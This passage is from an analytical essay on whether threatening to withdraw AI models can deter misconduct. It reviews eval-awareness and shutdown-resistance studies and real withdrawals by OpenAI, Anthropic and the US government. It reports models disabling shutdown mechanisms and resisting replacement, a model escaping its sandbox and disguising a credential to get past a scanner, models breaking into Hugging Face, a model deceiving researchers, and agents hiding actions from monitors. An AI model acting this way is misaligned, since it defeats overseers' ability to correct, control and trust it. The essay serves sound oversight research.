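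Two other pieces of work from November 2026 address that gap, with results that seem to conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the conduct of six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. Telling agents that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for made a large one. Naming the right purpose moved success rates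 in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also said what the benchmark measured.

If a model mistakes a threat of withdrawal for a test of honesty under pressure, it may behave well because it thinks its honesty is being tested. The overseer would then wrongly conclude that the threat had deterred it.

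A system that suspects a test may even think punishment more likely. A developer loses relatively little by holding back a model it has not yet released, so the penalty for misbehaving is more credible in a pre-release test than after release. A system that weighed consequences would then behave best when it suspected a test and worst when it was sure it was in valuable use.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,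 it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. The mismatch between what the model said and what it did is the more troubling finding for deterrence. If a model can act so contrary to its stated view of the harm, it could also act contrary to its stated view of the overseer's resolve.

Overseers have also given models some reason for distrust. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. Nobody meant to mislead Claude, but a later model that reads about the incidents learns that what overseers tell a model about its circumstances can be false.

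### Signalling to a system that the overseer trained

The theory of costly signals assumes that the receiver forms its own beliefs. A developer shapes many of its models' beliefs through training, and could in principle train a model on thousands of invented reports of expensive withdrawals. A model that believed them would expect withdrawal even though the developer had given up almost nothing. A developer without resolve could do this as easily as a resolute one, so a model that understood this would have little reason to trust its memory of the record.

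The proposal seems to face a dilemma. If AI systems believe whatever is in their training data, the overseer doesn't need to withdraw anything, but if they don't, real withdrawals may not convince them.

The dilemma is less severe for very expensive withdrawals. Withdrawing a product with millions of users leaves traces in company accounts, lawsuits, rivals' sales figures and customers' complaints. All of these would be hard to fake consistently, especially if the model can search the web itself. Withdrawing a minor product leaves little that anyone could check. So the size of a loss may matter both because an ordinary overseer would be reluctant to bear a large one and because a large one is harder to fake.

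Developers also have a reason not to invent withdrawals, because if a model or a journalist caught them, they would find it harder to be believed about real withdrawals and much else.

### Would the model lose anything?

A system with a goal it can advance only while running has a reason to avoid withdrawal, whatever the goal is. So deterrence doesn't require the system to fear withdrawal or have any other feelings.

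The threat of withdrawal can work only on systems whose goals extend beyond their current task, and many systems may have no such goals. A coding agent might finish its task in an hour, while its overseer might need weeks to discover a defection, investigate it and withdraw the model. If the agent cared only about that task, withdrawal would come too late to matter to it.

A successor with different goals has no reason to care about its predecessor's withdrawal for the predecessor's sake. But it could still learn from it, as a burglar can learn from the prison sentence of another burglar he has never met. The less the two systems have in common, the less the successor can learn.

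The threat of withdrawal can be weaker when a system and its successor share goals. If a system expects its successor to pursue the same goals about as well, it loses little when the overseer replaces it. A rollback to an earlier version with the same goals might hardly be a penalty.

Some researchers have asked models directly how they would trade shutdown against something else. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models they were playing a game where the aim was to maximise points and choosing 1, 2 or 3 would earn that many. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time instead. The researchers collected 50 answers at each severity level and estimated the switching point, the level at which a model would choose 3 half the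 time.

| Model | Switching point for shutdown | Switching point for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | Above 10 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No effect of severity | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The other three models showed no statistically significant response to the severity of either penalty. GPT-5 mostly took the three points no matter how severe the shutdown was. GPT-4o mostly gave them up even at level 0, which meant no shutdown, so it was probably reacting to the wording rather than the penalty.

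Mikaelson and colleagues interpret a deletion level of 5 as a 50% chance of deletion. On that interpretation, Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% risk of deletion for one extra point but not a 50% risk, while a 10% risk deterred Opus 4.1. This comes close to measuring the deterrence threshold b, although the penalties in the game were imaginary.

Across 48 combinations of model and outcome, Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only five and no trade-off in 26. They also tested whether models avoided the penalties just to keep earning points. Telling the models that this was the final round should then have removed the aversion, but the results were inconsistent with purely strategic play. A threat of withdrawal may therefore affect two models in completely different ways, and its effect on the same model may depend on how the overseer words it.

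*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes more than 100,000 trials in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models a chance to interfere with their own shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. The highest rate was 97%, even under explicit instructions not to interfere. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. A different test asks a model to decide whether a new system should replace an old one, and casts it sometimes as the old system and sometimes as the new one. A model shows bias if it invents switching costs to protect its place as the old system, but dismisses the same costs when cast as the new one.

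Self-preservation may not explain such results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and judged the evidence positive but weak. In one of them, which tested 16 models, a model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so the models may simply have been solving the immediate problem. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation, not about themselves. Neither study examined subtler or longer-term strategies.

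Even clear evidence that models resist shutdown would not show that deterrence works. In these experiments, the model tries to stop an imminent shutdown. Deterrence requires a model to behave well now because misconduct could lead to a shutdown much later. A model that resists imminent shutdown might ignore that distant threat, or respond to it by hiding its misconduct.

### When withdrawal is not the end

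In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

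For a model that minds never running again, this promise changes withdrawal from a permanent end to storage of unknown length. That should give the model less reason to resist withdrawal, if Palisade's finding about permanence holds more widely. But it should also weaken the model's reason to comply. If the prospect of preservation led the system in the introductory example to rate defection that ends in withdrawal at −1 instead of −3, its threshold would rise from 0.4 to 2/3, and an overseer with a reputation of 0.5 would no longer deter it.

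The promise covers all publicly released models, so a model that defects is as likely to be preserved as one that complies. An overseer could restore some of the penalty by making preservation depend on good conduct, but this would also bring back the motive to resist that the policy was meant to reduce.

The promise changes little for a model whose goal is to achieve something in the world. Stored weights can't pursue a goal, so withdrawal is nearly as bad as deletion for such a model unless it expects to return in time to be useful.

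A company that preserves the models it withdraws is less reluctant to withdraw them, which makes the threat of withdrawal a little easier to believe. But preservation also makes it easier for the company to restore a model, with its fault uncorrected, when customers complain.

### Language models as players

Researchers could run an experiment in which language models play the rivals in the chain-store game, but most studies of language models in strategic games have addressed other questions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models now play competitive games more alike, while their willingness to cooperate still differs between providers and generations. If that applies to dealings with an overseer, later models may calculate more like the rivals in Kreps and Wilson's theory than Tingley and Walter's students did,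 but that would not show that the models care about being withdrawn.

A useful experiment would show models a record of past withdrawals and then give them a chance to gain by breaking a rule. Researchers could vary how much the overseer had lost by making the withdrawals, how much the present system was worth, and whether the record came from the overseer or an independent source. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the proposal's central claim remains untested on the systems it concerns.

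### Deterrence or training?

Deterrence changes what a system expects to happen but not its goals. Developers can also change a system's dispositions directly, and this works whether or not the system has any opinion about their resolve.

Training can directly shape how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short exchanges in which the answers treated continued operation as worth protecting, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models were then tested in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. Answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing had the strongest effect. In one typical result, the model argued openly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side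 Effects* (2026) also treats resistance to shutdown as a trait that training can target. It defines the opposite as graceful acceptance, and its list of 32 forbidden keywords includes "shutdown" and "survival", apparently to keep the training examples from naming the trait outright.

Training makes it hard to tell whether a withdrawal has deterred anything. A developer that withdraws a misbehaving model will normally try to train the fault out of the next one, so training alone may explain any improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only what it reads about the overseer's record. Any difference in behavior would then come from the model's beliefs, but researchers would still need to rule out that it was behaving differently because it thought it was being tested.

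The two approaches can also work against each other. Suppose training made the system in the introductory example indifferent between complying and being withdrawn for defecting, valuing both at 0. Tolerated defection would still be worth +2, so the system would gain by defecting unless withdrawal were certain, and its threshold would be 1. *Existential Indifference* argues that an aligned superintelligence must have no drive to preserve itself. A developer that achieved this would have a system that let people switch it off, but could no longer influence it by threatening to do so. Its good behaviour would then depend only on its other goals.

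## What have developers' own withdrawals shown?

Developers have already left a record of how they treat AI systems, which later systems may or may not learn from. Some of the best-documented cases involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o, removed the model from ChatGPT, brought it back after protests and then retired it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, after several of its models had escaped their restrictions, OpenAI paused training twice and dropped a model it had planned to sell.

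### Four days of flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

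OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the model's flattery to changes in training, including a new reward for thumbs-up ratings from users. The company thought that the changes together had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version because users in a small trial liked it, and soon regretted the decision.

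OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, so the update broke them. But if the company's account is right, the model flattered people because training had rewarded it for pleasing them. Nothing suggests that it chose to break a rule, so this was not defection in the sense used here.

The rollback is also very weak evidence of OpenAI's resolve. OpenAI went back to a version it had been running a week earlier, and customers never lost their service. Publicity gave the company another reason to act. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about software and AI, called the flattery "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. A company with no resolve would probably have done the same, so an observer can infer almost nothing from the rollback about a $10 billion withdrawal.

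OpenAI's promises afterwards may matter more. It promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when its measurements looked good. In Fearon's terms, this ties the company's hands, but it did not commit OpenAI to withdrawing a model already on sale.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people had lost a tool their work depended on, or suspected that OpenAI was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt bereaved. A Reddit post by someone who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes.

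By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that GPT-4o would return, and he called the sudden removal of models people relied on a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, adds that only paying customers got it back and that Altman planned to watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it.

A developer took a model out of use, met resistance and gave in within three days. This is the closest real case to an overseer tolerating a challenge. In the chain-store game, one such retreat permanently ruins a reputation for resolve.

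The analogy fails because it was customers who objected to the removal, while GPT-4o itself had not defied anyone. OpenAI had also removed the model because it wanted everyone on the new one, not because of misconduct. Even a resolved overseer has no reason to make its customers miserable over a product decision. Resolved and irresolute overseers would therefore both be likely to reverse such a removal, so the reversal should barely change what later systems think of OpenAI's resolve.

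The episode should change what observers think of the stakes. Altman seemed surprised by how attached people were, and wrote that the attachment felt stronger than with earlier kinds of technology. Before that weekend, an observer might have guessed that dropping an old model would do little harm if a better one was ready. Afterwards, they would have to expect angry customers and cancelled subscriptions too. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 0.5, if attachment doubles the cost of withdrawing a system, the chance that its overseer will withdraw it falls by about 30%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the overseer.

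This is more troubling because people missed GPT-4o's warmth, which is hard to separate from the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April and said it had reduced further in GPT-5. During the weekend of the reversal, as Platformer recounts, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who appeared to believe them. The same trait can therefore make a model more harmful and harder to withdraw, without the model intending either.

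If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because of that trait, the reversal would have been damaging evidence about its resolve, though customers might also have protested less. Platformer advised AI companies to give people several months' notice before shutting off a model, unless there was a risk of catastrophic harm. Many of the protesters might have accepted a similar exception. If so, a withdrawal for safety would provoke less backlash than the removal of GPT-4o did.

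### Retirement at 0.1%

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models let people choose a friendlier style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which connects its models to other software.

Quiroz-Gutierrez put GPT-4o's remaining daily users at about 100,000 and found them as devoted as ever. Thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some people started building their own versions of it through the API, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

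An observer could learn little from the cost of this withdrawal, even on a generous estimate. If all 100,000 people paid $20 a month and every one of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year. In the Pareto example, an overseer that had accepted a loss of $24 million over misconduct would have about a 5% chance of accepting one of $10 billion, compared with 1% for an overseer with no record. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many of these customers would have stayed and OpenAI no longer had to run an extra model for them. OpenAI also didn't give misconduct as its reason for the retirement, which was routine and incomplete. The savings in money and maintenance are enough to explain the decision, and a wish to avoid lawsuits over a model with a history of flattering vulnerable people might be too.

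OpenAI spent the six months between the two removals improving the replacements, until few people still minded losing the original. An overseer with that much time can make almost any withdrawal easy, which makes the threat to withdraw more believable but does nothing to build a reputation for resolve. Six months would also be of little use against a system that was already doing serious damage.

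Advance notice seems to have helped Anthropic too. It announced in May 2025 that it would retire three models in its Claude 3 family and shut them off two months later. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, which included an attempt to resurrect it. The funeral suggests real attachment, but the reaction was much milder than the one OpenAI faced a few days later.

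### Two models, one break-in

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 came closer to punishing misconduct, but none withdrew a deployed product from customers.

The first concerned a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that its own staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which researchers told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, while the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing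 this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI cut off staff access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, added a monitor that could pause a session, and then restored limited access.

This case best fits the idea of defection, because the model knew about a control and worked around it. But the company lost only some weeks' use of an internal tool, and any engineer takes a faulty tool offline to repair it. An observer can conclude that OpenAI will interrupt a model that has no customers. How a later system would interpret the interruption depends on what it cares about. The interruption may look trivial because the model came back. But retraining had changed the model, and a system that wanted to keep its goals would have more to fear from that than from the weeks offline.

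A second incident is more revealing because it involved both an unreleased model and one on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had since deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's latest publicly available model according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI's listed responses to the break-in included tighter controls on its own infrastructure and help for Hugging Face, but not taking Sol off sale.

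Two models from one company took part in the same break-in. The company withdrew the one that earned nothing and apparently kept selling the one that earned a great deal. This is what we would expect if developers are less willing to withdraw models that earn them more money.

An innocent explanation for keeping Sol on sale fits almost as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that, by OpenAI's account, the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. For the test, OpenAI had also weakened both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that guard its products. The version of Sol that customers used was therefore safer than the one that broke in, and withdrawing it might have prevented very little. A resolute overseer could reasonably have kept it on sale. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right,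 but either way it would give a later system with many customers no reason to worry about being withdrawn.

### Pauses that everyone expected to end

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to this and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold when the statement appeared on 18 August.

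OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. This resembles one of Quek's installment costs, because OpenAI will have to keep paying it. The spending is a costly sign that the company takes misbehaviour seriously, but it doesn't show a willingness to withdraw systems, because monitoring is also a way to avoid withdrawals.

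OpenAI was not entirely free to choose. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. Keeping an expensive promise is modest evidence of resolve, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the policy. It had a sensible reason, since much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Even so, a promise does little to constrain an overseer who can revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

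The pause also never put Astra's release in doubt. As early as 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. The pause showed observers that OpenAI would delay a valuable model by some weeks, but did not show that it would give one up.

Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. That could be true, but the absence of pauses could have other explanations, and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models that summer.

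OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

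The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI paused training to distract from bad news. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. But if the pause lasted 11 days, a figure that only a minor outlet gives, it began around 20 September, several days before the disclosure. In that case OpenAI did not pause training as a distraction, though it may still have chosen a convenient moment to announce the pause.

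OpenAI kept selling its products during the pause, and it launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week it announced the pause. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. By Gryglewicz and Kolb's reasoning, more pauses of this size would add nothing to its reputation.

Reuters reported two other facts that a later system might weigh more heavily than the pause. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two groups of outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. This matters because an overseer, however resolved, can't punish actions it doesn't notice. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

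### A model that never went on sale

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it did so because the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said more gently that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

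News agencies disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. The Associated Press report, which also ran as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called it a delay. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company would not release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that was much the same model as GPT-6.1 with its faults trained out, "delay" was the better word, because the model was released only a few weeks late under a new version number.

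The cancellation gives clearer evidence of motive than the other cases. The reported cause was misconduct, much of which looked deliberate, and no law or court required OpenAI to act. The cancellation was also consistent with the company's 2025 promise to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, and observers should give the company some credit for that.

The sacrifice was small, however. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so OpenAI gave up the improvement from one version to the next, for less than two months. An ordinary overseer also had plenty of reasons to cancel the release. An agent that ignores instructions is a poor product and could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's conference for software developers was due to open the next day, and one of its executives was expected at a White House meeting on AI that same day, while politicians were pressing the industry to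 slow down. If 90% of ordinary overseers and every resolved one would have cancelled the release in these circumstances, a reputation of 0.2 would rise to about 0.22.

Because researchers caught GPT-6.1 Astra in tests, the case also gives later systems one more reason to behave well when they suspect a test.

### The cases against the five tests

The table applies the five tests of an informative withdrawal to OpenAI's decisions.

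| Case | Freely chosen? | Cost to OpenAI | Cause | Kept up until the fault was fixed? | Visible to later systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update rolled back, April 2025 | Yes, amid bad press | Small, with the previous version ready | Flattery, which training had rewarded | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | Yes | Unknown, but enough to change its mind | Launch of GPT-5 | No, reversed within three days | Yes |
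| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Yes | Small, with 0.1% of users choosing it each day | Low use | No fault given | Yes |
| Staff access to a long-running model paused, 2026 | Yes | Some weeks of internal use | Evading controls | Yes, by OpenAI's own tests | Yes, but with few dates |
| Hugging Face prototype locked away, July 2026 | Yes, after harm to another company | A research tool | Break-in | Yes, as of late July | Yes |
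| Training slowed, summer 2026 | Partly, since its policy required a pause | "Great", with no figure | Hacking ability and the break-in | Partly, with some work still on hold in mid-August | Yes |
| Training paused, September 2026 | Yes, under political pressure | Probably 11 days of training | Unauthorised internet access | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes, perhaps after a few days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | Yes, under political pressure | Under two months of an improved version | Reported deception and overreach | It never went on sale | Yes, but reports conflict |

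The cost column is the weakest. OpenAI published a reason for nearly every decision and a fairly exact timeline for some, but it gave no cost figure for any of them. A later system could not learn from these statements how large a loss the company had accepted, which is the information it would most need.

OpenAI has acted against apparent misconduct in a model that had no customers and has removed, for other reasons, a model that customers loved. No case combines misconduct with a valued model, so there is no close precedent for withdrawing a valuable system that misbehaves.

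A simple rule that ignores resolve would have predicted most of these decisions: OpenAI gives up a model when it has an adequate replacement or when nobody is paying for the model. The replacement was the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra in September. In August 2025 OpenAI believed GPT-5 was an adequate replacement, but it backed down when customers disagreed. An AI system trying to predict its own treatment should consider how easily its overseer could replace it.

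That rule rests on eight decisions by one company, and a resolved overseer might have made the same ones, since none of the cases called for stronger action. The decisions don't show what OpenAI would do about a misbehaving system that brought in $10 billion and had no substitute. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from paying customers in June 2026, but only after a government directive.

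## What have withdrawals ordered by governments shown?

The US Commerce Department issued a directive that, within hours, cut off every customer's access to a leading company's best models. No developer is known to have voluntarily withdrawn its best models from every customer. But the officials who made the decision did not lose the revenue, as a developer would, so the case is evidence about a different kind of overseer.

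### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against its use for hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arose because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

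Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

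On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the models down. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the threat. Anthropic kept the models on sale. Just after 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

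The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* counts roughly 100 of them, including companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

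### Two accounts of the bypass

The government never published a full explanation. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the most detailed account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to act.

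Officials also feared that China could copy the model by studying its answers, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan recount that Anthropic had already lost some officials' trust. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale. The bypass may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

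Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests supported this, as every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only the sort of questions that defenders ask. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to every company would stop all new releases.

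If Anthropic was right, the order denied attackers almost nothing. Officials may still have had reason to act before they knew how far the technique could go. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. On that account, officials were reacting to the company's response at least as much as to the flaw, and meant the order as punishment.

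### What other developers could learn

The order showed that the US government would act against a leading product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made the same point at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal.

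Whether other companies should have felt threatened depends on why the government chose Anthropic. The two had been in a dispute since the winter, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this history led some people to suspect that officials were targeting Anthropic in particular. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to the dispute.

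Suppose another developer had thought there was a 20% chance that the government would act against any company with a dangerous model, a 20% chance that it would act only against companies it disliked, and a 60% chance that it would act against nobody. The order rules out the last possibility and fits the other two equally well, so each rises to 50%. A developer on good terms with the White House now sees a 50% chance of facing a similar order, up from 20%. A developer on bad terms sees one as certain, up from 40%. The order therefore deters developers the government likes much less than those it dislikes.

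The government's next move made the broader explanation more likely. Later in June it asked OpenAI, without issuing a formal order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied and at first gave the model to only about 20 approved organisations, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he did not want such limits to become normal. The company released the model generally on 9 July, after what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

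OpenAI's agreement looks like deterrence, but the company might have agreed even without the Anthropic order. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that order. The paper mills discussed earlier are clearer evidence that firms learn from one another's punishment, because many of them improved without receiving any request.

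Developers also had trouble working out which conduct the government had punished. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection, and government testers had helped probe the safeguards beforehand. When Lutnick lifted the controls, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded him. The safest lesson for another company was to quickly do what the White House asked, and such obedience may or may not make models safer.

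The government also might not do the same again. An order takes little more than staff time, but it does political damage. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that European lawmakers called the episode proof of an American "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI. By the end of June, even Sacks, who had defended the order, was warning against restricting access to American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

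Most of the financial cost fell on Anthropic. A model that would have earned $10 billion a year at a steady rate would lose about $520 million in sales over 19 days off the market. The actual loss is unknown, and missing the first weeks after a launch may do more damage than this estimate suggests. Investors seem to have recovered from the shock. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion during the suspension to $720 billion afterwards, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic ended its first day as a public company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a company can survive such an order, even though it does real damage.

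### What later AI systems could learn

An AI system could learn little from the June order about what would happen if it defected. Fable 5 answered prompts that people had written to get past its safeguards, and nothing suggests that it chose to break a rule. The order therefore doesn't meet the condition that a system's own misconduct should have caused the withdrawal. A later system could as easily conclude that being skilled at hacking puts a model at risk of withdrawal, however well it behaves.

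The penalty was also light for the system. Anthropic changed the filter around Fable, but apparently not Fable itself, before putting it back on sale. A system that wanted to keep its goals and stay in use would have lost 19 days of deployment.

Anthropic's compliance with the order reveals little about its resolve, since the company acted under threat of criminal penalties. Its earlier refusal is hardly more informative, because Anthropic thought the finding trivial, and even a resolved overseer would not withdraw a model over something it considered trivial.

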